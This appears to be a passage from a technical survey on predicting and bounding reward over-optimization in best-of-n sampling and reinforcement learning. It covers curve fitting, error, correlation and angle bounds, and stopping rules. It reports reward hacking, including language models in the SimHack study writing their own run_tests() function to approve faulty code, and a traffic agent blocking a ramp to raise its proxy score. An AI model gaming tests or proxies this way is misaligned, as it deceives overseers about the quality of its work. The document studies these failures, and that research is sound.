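A developer could make the stronger assumption that the curve follows a specific formula, such as the best-of-n form R(d) = d(α − βd) that Gao and colleagues fitted, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. As the first section showed, measurements at two strengths then determine both coefficients and the peak. The developer could measure the true reward at small n, where optimization takes little compute and is probably harmless, and try to calculate where the peak will be.

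Assuming a shape for the curve can go badly wrong, as the almost-perfect-proxy example shows. Suppose the developer measures the true reward without error at n = 1, 4 and 16, and takes the value at n = 1 as the baseline.

| World | Gain at n = 4 | Gain at n = 16 | Peak by the formula | Actual peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1/1,000 | 0.297 | 0.426 | n ≈ 340 | n = 31 |
| q = 0 | 0.300 | 0.441 | n ≈ 1,250 | none |

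In the first world, a developer who followed the formula to n = 340 would get a true reward of 0.71, whereas stopping at n = 31 would have given 0.94. In the second world, the formula predicts a peak that doesn't exist, because a curve of this form with a positive β must eventually turn down. The measurements contain no noise, so more labels at the same strengths would give the same wrong answers. Measurements at a third strength could show that the formula fits poorly, but only over the range they cover.

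Gao and colleagues had better grounds for their formula than this developer has, because it correctly predicted results well beyond the range they used to choose it. That supports the formula for their models and data, but the curves in the table have a different shape.

### Carrying a curve over from earlier runs

A developer could reuse coefficients from old runs instead of fitting the formula to a new one. Gao and colleagues found that their coefficients change smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the number of parameters in the reward model. Someone who had measured the curves for several small reward models could extend the trend to a larger one and estimate where its curve peaks before collecting any true rewards for it.

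Only the ratio α/β has to carry over, because the peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at log d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. If the new gold reward uses a scale twice as large, both coefficients double and the peak stays where it was. For best-of-n, overestimating the ratio by 10 percent makes the estimated KL divergence at the peak 21 percent too high. For reinforcement learning, the same error can move the peak much further because the ratio is in an exponent. If the true ratio were 3, the peak would be at about 55 nats, but an estimate of 3.3 would put it at about 99.

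*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) is the most thorough test of prediction from earlier runs. It covers 325 reinforcement learning runs that trained language models on programming problems with known loopholes. The runs used 33 training recipes, which differed in features such as model size, problem order, learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem. In the main environment, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but did not supply it. A model could earn full reward by writing its own version that approved faulty code.

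Deng and colleagues call the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks the *onset* of reward hacking. To find it, they ran every answer against a hidden set of correct tests and labelled it correct, a hack or other. An answer that solved the problem but also contained a rigged test function counted as a hack. The onset is therefore not the turning point. The share of correct answers may peak well before hacks reach one half, or it may keep rising for a while if hacks at first replace answers that would have been wrong.

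The simulator, SimHack, tracks only the probabilities of the three labels on each problem, not the model's weights. At each step it draws answers from these probabilities, then adjusts them according to which kinds of answer earned reward. It learns the size of the adjustments from earlier runs, including how much a rewarded hack on one problem raises the probability of hacks on others. To predict a new run, it needs the new model's starting probabilities, and repeated simulations then give a range of possible onsets.

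The researchers fitted SimHack to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict when runs of a 4-billion-parameter model would start to hack under eight recipes. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3 percent on average, while an estimate of the median from five real runs of the same recipe was off by 23.5 percent. Evidently, runs with identical settings can start to hack at quite different times.

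The figure of 11.3 percent probably understates the error slightly. On one recipe, which had a lower learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero. The study assigns the final training step to any run that never reaches the threshold, so these runs most likely never reached it. The errors on the other seven recipes range from 8 to 19 percent and average 12.9 percent. This is still accurate enough to be useful. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems, and in real training onset came 96.6 percent later on average with these than with four standard orderings.

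SimHack uses no true labels from the new run once training has begun, but before then it needs many, covering every answer in the reference runs and the new model's initial answers. The researchers labelled 1,024 initial answers for each of 992 problems. A computer can label answers to programming problems, but for a goal such as helpfulness, people or a stronger model would have to provide the labels.

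Both methods assume that the new run resembles the old ones. For the coefficients, this means that the new reward model's ratio α/β lies on the old trend, and for SimHack, that rewarded behaviour spreads between problems as it did before. If the assumption holds, the curve or the simulator predicts the new run, with the uncertainty described above, but proxy data from that run can't confirm that it holds.

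### When a new run departs from the old pattern

Seemingly minor changes can move or remove a peak. Gui and colleagues had the reward model Tulu-3 8B score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems twice, once with the question and once without it. With the question, correctness was highest at n = 64 and had barely changed by n = 256. Without it, correctness peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256.

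The curve also depends on which model writes the answers. When the Eurus reward model chose among answers to the programming problems, correctness fell by only 1.1 points between the peak and n = 32 with answers from Llama 3 8B, but by 17.8 points with answers from Claude 3 Haiku. A developer who had measured only the Llama curve and applied it to Haiku would have had little warning of the larger drop.

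An older result shows a more abrupt failure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained small networks in simulators of traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and increased the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In one traffic task, the network controlled a car joining a highway. The true objective included short average journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and never let it merge. The many cars on the highway then drove faster, which raised the proxy score, but the average journey became longer because the waiting car never arrived.

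Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition, and found one with four of their nine proxies. A trend fitted to the smaller networks would have missed the drop, because none of those networks used the strategy that caused it. The researchers concluded that extending visible trends does not catch every case of reward hacking.

Those networks were tiny by current standards, and later evidence from language models is mixed. In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the largest policy peaked much earlier than the small ones, so the small runs would have predicted its peak poorly. Deng and colleagues predicted the behavior of a 4-billion-parameter model quite well from one with 0.6 billion. They also observed that a model which hardly hacks at first may discover a loophole and rapidly exploit it more, and that a higher initial rate of hacking does not always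 mean an earlier onset.

The contents of the reference runs may explain much of this difference. SimHack learned from runs in which the small model was already exploiting the loophole, and its targets had the same loophole and drew on the same pool of problems. For a second loophole, where models memorized the visible examples instead of solving the problem, the researchers refitted the simulator on runs from that environment. Their results therefore support predicting when a known hack will take over. The car on the ramp was a new hack, and the smaller networks' runs contained no examples from which to learn its effect.

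In best-of-n with a fixed reference policy, a single doubling of n can lower the true reward by only a limited amount, so a developer who measures the true reward at every doubling can't miss a sharp drop between two measurements. Replacing the reference policy or the proxy removes this protection, because it changes m(u) and therefore the whole curve, including its value at small n.

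## Assuming a bound on the size of the reward error

A developer who can't predict the curve for a new proxy may still have some idea of how wrong that proxy can be. A bound on the proxy's error restricts m(u), the average true reward at each proxy quantile, so it may rule out some turning points. How much it rules out depends on whether the bound holds for every output or only on average.

### A bound that holds for every output

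Suppose the proxy score and the true reward of an output never differ by more than ε. Their averages at any given n then differ by at most ε as well. Write P(n) for the average proxy score at n, and n* for the turning point. For any other n,

P(n*) ≥ R(n*) − ε ≥ R(n) − ε ≥ P(n) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because the average true reward is highest at n*. That peak must therefore lie where the average proxy score is within 2ε of its maximum. Even if optimization never stops, the average true reward can end up at most 2ε below its peak, because the error is bounded and the average proxy score doesn't fall as n grows.

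As in the almost-perfect-proxy example, let the proxy score equal the quantile u, so that P(n) = n/(n+1). With ε = 0.05, if there is a peak, it must satisfy n/(n+1) ≥ 0.9, so it is at n = 9 or later. A developer who never stops loses at most 0.1.

The lower limit of 9 is correct but could be higher, because the argument ignores that a single function m has to produce the errors at every n. One more draw raises the proxy average by 1/((n+1)(n+2)), and the best-of-n weights imply that errors of up to ε can reduce this gain by at most 2ε × (n/(n+1))ⁿ/(n+1). With ε = 0.05, the possible reduction is smaller than the gain until n = 25, so the peak can't come before n = 25. The bound on the error sets no upper limit, because a perfect proxy satisfies it and has no peak. If the proxy overrates only the top millionth of outputs, each by 0.05, the peak is near n = 4,500.

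Under this bound too, the guaranteed true reward, P(n) − ε, rises with every draw, so the stopping point that maximizes it is the largest n the developer can sample.

Few real proxies satisfy such a bound with a useful ε. In the almost-perfect-proxy example, the bugged outputs score close to 1 but are worth 0, so ε would have to be about 1, which is the full range of the reward. *Correlated Proxies* rejects uniform bounds because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some situations. The car that blocks the highway ramp is one example, since the cars behind it may wait forever.

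### A bound on the average error

The claim that a proxy is accurate on average is easier to defend. Let δ be the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, which is the square root of the average squared difference between proxy score and true reward over that policy's outputs.

Write e(u) for the average amount by which the proxy overrates outputs at quantile u. The mean square of e(u) is at most δ², because averaging within a quantile can only cancel errors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product, then gives

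|P(n) − R(n)| = |∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ e(u) du| ≤ √(∫₀¹ n²·u²ⁿ⁻² du) × √(∫₀¹ e(u)² du) ≤ δn/√(2n − 1).

The factor multiplying δ is 1 at n = 1, 7.1 at n = 100, and close to √(n/2) for large n.

In the almost-perfect-proxy example with q = 1/1,000, the error is close to 1 on one in 1,000 outputs and 0 on the rest, so δ = 0.0316. A developer who knows only δ and the proxy scores can guarantee a true reward of at least n/(n+1) − 0.0316n/√(2n − 1).

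| n | Average proxy score | Largest possible error | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.032 | 0.468 | 0.499 |
| 19 | 0.950 | 0.099 | 0.851 | 0.931 |
| 31 | 0.969 | 0.125 | 0.843 | 0.938 |
| 316 | 0.997 | 0.398 | 0.599 | 0.726 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.707 | 0.292 | 0.367 |

The guarantee is highest at n = 19, which makes that the worst-case stopping point, while the true reward peaks at n = 31. Stopping at 19 loses only 0.007 of true reward in this example. No better guarantee is possible at n = 19 without a further assumption, because a proxy whose overrating grows smoothly with u, reaching 0.19 for the best-scoring output, has the same δ and a true reward of exactly 0.851 at that n.

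The peak remains unknown. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the step from n to n + 1 shows that errors can reduce the gain from one more draw by at most δ√(n/(4n² − 1)). With δ = 0.0316, this bound first exceeds the proxy's gain of 1/((n+1)(n+2)) at n = 14. The peak may be at n = 14 or any larger n, or there may be no peak.

The guarantee weakens as n grows because δ measures accuracy on ordinary outputs, while best-of-n increasingly selects unusual ones. The selected output's quantile has density n at the very top, so an error there counts n times as much after selection as in an average over reference outputs. To keep the possible error below 0.1, the developer needs a δ below 0.014 at n = 100 and below 0.0045 at n = 1,000. The mean-square error has to roughly halve every time n doubles.

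For small δ, the guarantee is highest near n = 2/δ^(2/3), which is the cautious place to stop. When all of the error comes from worthless outputs at the top, the actual peak is near n = 1/δ, so the gap between the two grows as the proxy improves. With q = 1/100,000, the cautious stopping point is about 92 and the actual peak is at 316.

### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved general versions of these results in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, where the best choice also depends on how often the reference policy produces good answers. They compare best-of-n with some better policy and call the shortfall in true reward *regret*. The *coverage coefficient* C is the ratio of an output's probability under the better policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the better policy's outputs. For example, if 5 percent of the reference policy's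 answers are right, and the better policy is the reference policy restricted to right answers, C is 20.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough n, they showed that the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

C·log(1/δ)/n + δ√n.

The first term accounts for the risk that none of the n draws is as good as the better policy's answer, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term is the possible error derived above, up to a constant factor. The sum is smallest when n is proportional to (C·log(1/δ)/δ)^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which regret grows like δ√n, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove that term.

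This n minimizes an upper bound on regret, so it may not be the turning point. Calculating it would require C, which depends on how common good answers are and therefore on the true reward. If C is ten times larger, the recommended n is 4.6 times larger. The theorem also leaves the constant unspecified and applies to one prompt at a time, each with its own C and δ. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know the n at which over-optimization begins, especially for individual prompts.

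They propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the number of samples from the strength of optimization. It works as follows:

1. Draw n answers from the reference policy and score them with the proxy.
2. Give each answer the weight (score − λ)/β, or 0 if this is negative, where β is a setting and λ makes the average weight equal to 1.
3. Go through the answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one accepted.

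Because the weights grow only in proportion to the score, a rare answer with a wrongly inflated score can't dominate the output, however many samples the developer draws. For any fixed β and all sufficiently large n, the regret is at most a constant times δ√C + βC + δ²/β, so more sampling can't push the true reward below a certain level. With the best β, about δ/√C, the regret is of order δ√C, and no method can guarantee a better result in every case, apart from a constant factor.

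The developer now has to find the right β instead of the right n, and the right β depends on the same unknown δ and C. In one test on school mathematics problems, with a small reward model and 8,192 answers to choose from, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the reference policy, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest of the four reward models, best-of-n did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1 percent compared with 12.4 percent for InferenceTimePessimism. The researchers reported results with the best β for each comparison, and finding that β requires the correct answers.

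### Bounding the correlation instead

A proxy that differs from the true reward only in scale still has a nonzero root-mean-square error. *Correlated Proxies* avoids this problem by assuming a correlation instead. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward, over outputs of the reference policy, is r, where r > 0. A small mean-square error implies a high correlation, because r is at least 1 − f if the mean-square error is at most a fraction f of the true reward's variance.

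The main theorem uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average, over the optimized policy's outputs, of the ratio of new to old probability, minus 1. If both gains over the reference policy are measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far its average can move when the policy changes.

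For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). At n = 1,000 it is 499, while the KL divergence is only 5.9 nats. The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to outputs that the reference policy rarely produces, and a large reward error on those outputs can have little effect on the average error.

In the almost-perfect-proxy example with q = 1/1,000, the correlation is 0.994. The guaranteed gain then peaks at 1.24 standard deviations when n = 18 and stays positive until n is about 500. If the developer can assume a correlation of only 0.5, the guaranteed gain peaks at n = 3 and disappears at n = 5.

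*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the reference policy's level, and its theorem protects against that rather than against passing the turning point. In the example, true reward starts to fall after n = 31 but doesn't drop below its starting level until n is about 690.

Sometimes no policy can raise the lower bound above zero. This happens if the reference policy is already the best by the proxy, or if every improvement requires behavior that the reference policy never shows. It can also happen when improvement is possible within the reference policy's normal behavior. For every r between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs an environment where some policy increases both proxy and true reward, but no policy makes the bound positive.

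In the version for r up to 0.5, at least half of the proxy's variance comes from a situation where the policy's choice doesn't affect the reward. Improving behavior elsewhere produces only a small proxy gain compared with this variance, and the penalty outweighs that gain. For every r, there is also an environment where the bound can be positive and maximizing it gives the best true reward. A developer therefore can't tell from a high correlation alone whether the bound will be useful.

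The theorem suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training. The paper's language model experiment used a proxy with 70 million parameters and a gold reward model with 8 billion. The reference policy had a gold reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 when the researchers optimized the proxy without a penalty. It rose to 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty. Both penalized results use the penalty strength that performed best, and choosing that strength required the gold reward.

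Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly. They consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r and train the policy against the least favorable one. In standard deviations, the worst-case gain is

r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the almost-perfect-proxy example, the exact worst-case gain is highest at n = 17, where it is 1.28 standard deviations. Using the exact worst case instead of a lower bound therefore barely changes the stopping point. The actual gain at n = 17 is 1.48 standard deviations.

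The formula requires the optimized policy to produce only behavior that the reference policy sometimes produces. For any other behavior, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be. Best-of-n always meets this requirement because it only selects among reference outputs, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning may not.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed r. In one test, a simulated robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy wrongly gives a high reward for standing in a sprinkler. The reference policy had a true reward of 5.96. The policy trained with r = 0.4 reached 8.24, but those trained with r = 0.1 and r = 0.7 scored below 0.2.

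A developer could not have relied on the guarantee in these experiments. The reference policy gains nothing under any reward function, so its worst-case gain is zero. Liu and colleagues searched over nine values of r in each of four environments, and the worst-case gain of their trained policies was negative every time. Several of these policies improved the true reward, but the correlation assumption did not guarantee that they would.

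### The amount of training data as a bound

Aouad and colleagues base their recommended KL budget on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, which indicates the proxy's error less directly. Their model contains a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and a KL budget of K nats.

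The average gain in true reward over the reference policy is then at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit involving K holds however much data there is, because a policy that stays close to the reference policy can't concentrate much on the best answers. The other limit comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The gain can't exceed that from picking the best of those 2pM answers, which for normally distributed rewards grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

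Aouad and colleagues recommend a K of about log(pM), which is roughly where the two limits meet. This is difficult to apply because K depends heavily on p, which they don't measure. They describe p as a stylized measure of how far comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. For M = 300,000, the recommended K is 12.6 nats if p = 1, 5.7 nats if p = 1/1,000 and 1.1 nats if p = 1/100,000. In best-of-n, these values correspond to n of about 800,000, 800 and 7.

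Their experiments support the predicted height of the peak. For the smallest proxies, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward across ten values of M. A formula based on log M explained almost as much, 99.0 percent, but formulas based on √M and M explained only 80 and 57 percent.

The researchers fitted only the height of the peak against M. They did not test whether its location, the best KL divergence, grows like log(pM). If p stays fixed, their advice implies that the best n should grow roughly in proportion to M. Their M increased 500-fold and their largest n was 8,192, so they could have tracked this growth only if the best n started at about 16 or lower.

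The model also doesn't explain why true reward falls. To show that the predicted gain is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, any policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward, so a larger KL budget never does harm. Expected true reward rises with the budget and then levels off at roughly log(pM). With a real reward model, true reward can fall because the reward model makes errors that this ideal proxy doesn't, and M alone doesn't limit their size.

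### Where a bound could come from

A developer can't work out δ, r or p from the proxy's scores alone, and so needs either a belief about how the proxy was made or measurements of the true reward. For example, if the proxy is an accurate measurement of the true reward rounded to the nearest tenth, its error is at most 0.05. *Correlated Proxies* argues that designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behavior they have in mind. In ordinary traffic, for instance, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. This is a reason to expect some correlation under the reference policy, but it doesn't give a value for r.

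A developer can estimate a bound on δ by labeling outputs. Suppose the developer checks 3,000 random reference outputs and the proxy score equals the true reward on all of them. If the proxy were wrong on more than one output in a thousand, the probability of finding no errors would be less than 5 percent. Assuming that no single error exceeds 1, the developer can therefore be fairly confident that δ is at most 0.0316 and stop at n = 19. With 30,000 labels and no errors, the bound on δ falls to 0.01, but the stopping point rises only to n = 42. Labeling mostly high-scoring outputs would give more information about the errors that matter at large n.

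Liu and colleagues see no principled way to choose the correlation r when it is unknown. If some true labels are available, they suggest calculating the correlation in the labelled sample and using Fisher's transformation to get a confidence interval. With 100 labels and a sample correlation of 0.90, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. A cautious developer would use the lower end.

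This method can fail badly when errors are rare. In the almost-perfect-proxy example with q = 1/1,000, a random sample of 100 outputs has a 90 percent chance of containing no bugged output. If it contains none, the sample correlation is exactly 1 and the confidence interval shrinks to that single value. With r = 1, the penalty disappears from both formulas, so the developer would never stop optimizing.

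## Assuming a bound on the angle between proxy and true reward

The angle between proxy and true reward measures how much the two rewards differ in the direction they push a policy. Like a correlation, it ignores differences of scale. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) assumes a bound on this angle and derives a stopping rule that needs no other information about the true reward.

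### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question: a correct one, a slick but flawed one, and nonsense. Its policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, so every possible policy is a point in a triangle. At each corner, the model always gives the same answer. The true rewards of the three answers are 1, 0.6 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0. The expected value of either reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so it rises steadily in one direction across the triangle, like height on a tilted board.

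The model starts in the middle of the triangle, giving each answer a third of the time, and moves in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. It travels in a straight line until it reaches the edge where the probability of nonsense is 0. There the correct answer has probability 0.375 and the slick one 0.625, and the true reward has risen from 0.53 to its peak of 0.75. The probability of nonsense can't go below 0, so the path bends and follows the edge towards the slick answer. Along this edge the true reward falls to 0.60, while the proxy keeps rising, from 0.85 to 1.

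Tasks with many steps have the same geometry in more dimensions. The coordinates are now visit frequencies, one for each combination of a state s and an action a:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t).

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The expected total reward is still the sum of each frequency times the reward for that state and action. The frequencies that policies can produce fill a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state. With three states and two actions, the polytope has three dimensions and up to eight corners.

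Some differences between rewards don't affect which policy is better. In the triangle example, adding 5 to the reward of every answer raises every policy's score equally. Projecting a reward onto the polytope removes all the parts that don't affect the comparison, and the *projected angle* θ is the angle between the true and proxy rewards after projection. For the triangle, projecting means subtracting each reward's average over the answers, which leaves (0.47, 0.07, −0.53) for the true reward and (0.07, 0.47, −0.53) for the proxy. The angle between these vectors is 47°. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders.

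Inside the polytope, the path of steepest ascent runs parallel to the projected proxy, so any true reward within 90° of the proxy increases along it. The true reward can start to fall only where the path meets a face and bends. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along this path, so each bend turns the path further from the proxy's direction and adds to the risk that the true reward falls.

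### The stopping rule

Consider a step from policy A to policy B, and let the distance be the straight-line distance between their visit frequencies. For θ up to 90°, the main theorem states that some true reward within angle θ of the proxy is lower at B than at A if and only if

(proxy gain from A to B) / (distance from A to B) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy reward).

The proof uses the angle φ between the step and the projected proxy. The left side of the inequality equals cos φ times the length of the projected proxy. The least favorable true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ to the step. The step lowers this reward if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ. The rule is to stop before the first step that satisfies the inequality. A developer who can compute visit frequencies knows every quantity in the inequality except θ.

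The printed pseudocode reverses this condition. Its loop continues while the gain is at or below the threshold, so a program that followed it would normally halt before taking a step. The 2024 conference version repeats the mistake, but the accompanying corollary gives the correct condition, which the experiments used.

Suppose the projected proxy has length 1, and the path has three straight segments on which the proxy gains 1, 0.5 and 0.2 per unit of distance.

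| Bound on the angle | sin θ | Where the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| 40° | 0.64 | before the second segment |
| 20° | 0.34 | before the third segment |
| 10° | 0.17 | at the end of the path |

The exact bound matters only near the thresholds. The run stops at the first bend with any bound from just above 30° to 90°, and it finishes with any bound below about 11.5°.

The rule finds the earliest point at which the true reward could peak. Every true reward that the bound allows has risen on every step up to the stopping point, so none of them can peak earlier. The true reward may still peak later, because the proxy itself is one of the allowed true rewards, and it rises to the end of the path.

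This stopping point doesn't always have the best worst-case true reward on the path, although Karwowski and colleagues state that it does if the gain per unit of distance keeps falling. Suppose that each segment in the example has length 1, that the path stays on the first face it meets, and that the bound is 15°. The rule stops before the third segment, because the gain per unit of distance there is 0.2, which is less than sin 15°, or 0.26. For true rewards of length 1, the guaranteed gain since the start is 1.22 at that point, but it would be 1.25 at the end of the run. Some allowed true rewards fall on the third segment, but they had gained more than 1.22 before it and still end with a gain above 1.25.

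The almost-perfect-proxy example shows the same gap. With q = 1/1,000 and equally likely reference outputs, the angle is 6.3°, and the rule stops best-of-n at n = 14. The worst-case gain is highest at n = 17, and the true reward peaks at n = 31. Stopping at 14 loses little here, since the true reward is 0.919 there and 0.938 at the peak.

The same paper also proposes an objective that does target the worst case and is maximized over all policies rather than along one path. The objective is the component of a policy's visit frequencies in the direction of the projected proxy, minus tan θ times the perpendicular component. The researchers tested only the stopping rule.

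### The exact angle does not locate the peak

Even a developer who knew the exact angle couldn't calculate the turning point, because the angle determines how far the true reward points away from the proxy but not in which direction.

On the second segment of the example, the proxy gains 0.5 per unit, so the path is at 60° to the proxy. A true reward 40° from the proxy, on the side away from the path, is at 100° to the path and changes by cos 100° = −0.17 per unit. On the side nearer the path, it is at 20° to the path and changes by cos 20° = +0.94 per unit. The table below adds a third true reward, also 40° from the proxy, chosen to do as badly as possible on the last segment. As before, the path stays on the first face it meets.

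| True reward, 40° from the proxy | First segment | Second segment | Third segment | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the proxy from the second segment | +0.77 | −0.17 | −0.07 | first bend |
| Far side of the proxy from the third segment | +0.77 | +0.19 | −0.48 | second bend |
| Same side of the proxy as the second segment | +0.77 | +0.94 | +0.38 | none before the end |

The proxy, the path and the angle are the same in all three rows, so by the test in the first section, the peak is not identifiable. It could be at any bend in the path or at the end.

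In experiments, too, the angle is a poor predictor of where the true reward peaks. Karwowski and colleagues found that, in randomly generated environments, the true reward tended to peak earlier when the proxy was further from it, but the angle explained only about 12 percent of the variation in the peak's position.

### Results in small environments

The main experiments used environments small enough to solve exactly. These included grids in which an agent walks to a corner, grids with a cliff edge where it may slip, environments with random transitions between up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each environment, the researchers drew two random reward functions. They used one as the true reward and mixed it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from very close to the true reward to nearly unrelated to it.

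The experiments increase optimization strength in two ways. One method gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly and gradually shrinks it. The other picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's long-run value, and gradually strengthens the preference for high-value actions. Both methods only approximate the path of steepest ascent, but the guarantee doesn't depend on following that path because the theorem compares any two policies. If the gain per unit of distance rises and falls along the way, the rule may stop optimization too early, but it still won't stop it too late.

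In 19.3 percent of the 30,400 runs, true reward rose and then dropped. This share depends on the mixture of environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in real systems. The researchers found no drop in any run with the stopping rule, though numerical problems left 320 runs without a usable result. They knew both rewards and gave the rule the actual angle, so the experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't test whether anyone could have supplied θ without knowing the true reward.

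Stopping early reduced true reward by an average of about 10 percent in the random environments, 20 percent in the trees, 30 percent in the ordinary grids and 44 percent in the grids with a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was close to 0.1 percent, but some runs in every type of environment lost almost all the true reward. In other runs, stopping early produced more true reward than full optimization.

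Much of the lost reward comes from the four in five runs where true reward never dropped, so stopping early could only sacrifice some of it. When a drop did occur, the rule often stopped well before the peak. A line fitted to those runs suggests that stopping early helped on average only when full optimization would have reduced true reward by more than about 0.21 of the range between the worst and best policies, though the line explains only 23 percent of the variation. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential, and they report smaller losses when the angle is small.

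### Where the angle would come from

If the real angle is larger than the assumed bound, the guarantee no longer holds. In the three-segment example, a developer who assumes 10° optimizes to the end of the path. If the real angle is 40°, the true reward may fall by 0.48 per unit of distance on the last segment. In the worst case, the drop is as large as it would have been with no stopping rule. A bound that is too high is safe but may make the developer stop too early and miss some true reward, so a cautious developer would err on the high side.

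Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to choose θ. If the proxy comes from a learning algorithm, the developer might infer a bound from the algorithm and the amount of training data, although the researchers give no formula for this. Alternatively, experts could judge the true reward on a sample of behavior, and the developer could use their judgments to estimate the angle directly. The researchers say this is possible even in large environments.

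To estimate the angle directly, they rely on *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which develops a family of distances between reward functions that includes the projected angle. The worst-case loss from optimizing one reward in place of the other is low if and only if such a distance is small. *STARC* also tries to estimate one of these distances by sampling, using a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. It compares a reward function with an altered version that ranks all policies identically. The distance should have been 0, on a scale where 2 means opposite rewards, but the estimate was about 0.9.

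An estimate of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 53°. A developer who used that angle would stop as soon as the proxy gained less than 80 percent of its maximum per unit of distance, even though this proxy is flawless. The same method gave 1.71 for exactly opposite rewards, or about 117° instead of 180°. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues attribute the inflated distances to noise that the method always counts as positive. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, which is enough for choosing the better of two proxies, but the stopping rule needs the actual angle. The researchers also had a formula for the true reward that they could evaluate anywhere, whereas most developers would have a limited set of human judgments.

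A small angle is a strong assumption without evidence about how the proxy arose. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all reward functions are nearly at right angles to one another. A developer who could assume only that the angle is below 90° would have to stop at the first bend.

Good performance in ordinary use doesn't show that the angle is small either, because the angle weights states and actions that the current policy never reaches as heavily as those it does. In the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, a bound on the angle would have had to account for blocking the highway ramp before any network had tried it.

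A developer can also use the rule to decide when to seek more information, rather than when to stop for good. In the three-segment example with a bound of 40°, the developer would pause at the first bend and collect judgments of the true reward until the bound fell below 30°. The run could then continue to the second bend, and going past it would require a bound below about 11.5°. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a procedure of this type ends at the best policy for the true reward, provided that each request returns a better proxy and the bound eventually shrinks to zero. They leave its practical use to future work.

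### Language models

No one appears to have published a test of the stopping rule on a language model, and there are practical obstacles to running one. Calculating the projection exactly becomes impractical as the number of states grows, even in the small environments, and a language model has a state for every possible beginning of an answer. Training also changes the model's visit frequencies indirectly, by adjusting its weights, so their path may differ considerably from steepest ascent.

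The angle is also a poor measure for text. If we treat a whole answer as a single action, the cosine of the projected angle is the correlation between proxy and true reward across all possible answers, with each counted equally. Nearly all possible strings of characters are gibberish. Suppose both rewards are 0 for gibberish and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 for sensible answers, but the proxy ranks the sensible answers at random. The angle is then only about 15°, because the two rewards are equal for almost every string, even though the proxy is useless for choosing among sensible answers.

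A trained model already avoids gibberish, so optimization moves it only among sensible answers. If it starts by giving every sensible answer equally often, the proxy gains at most 0.19 of its projected length per unit of distance. This is below sin 15°, so the rule stops optimization at once, which is reasonable for a useless proxy. But the rule would also do this if the proxy had a correlation of 0.4 with true quality among the sensible answers, even though a small step towards higher-scoring answers would then raise the true reward. The correlation used in the previous section avoids this problem because it weights answers by how often the reference policy gives them.

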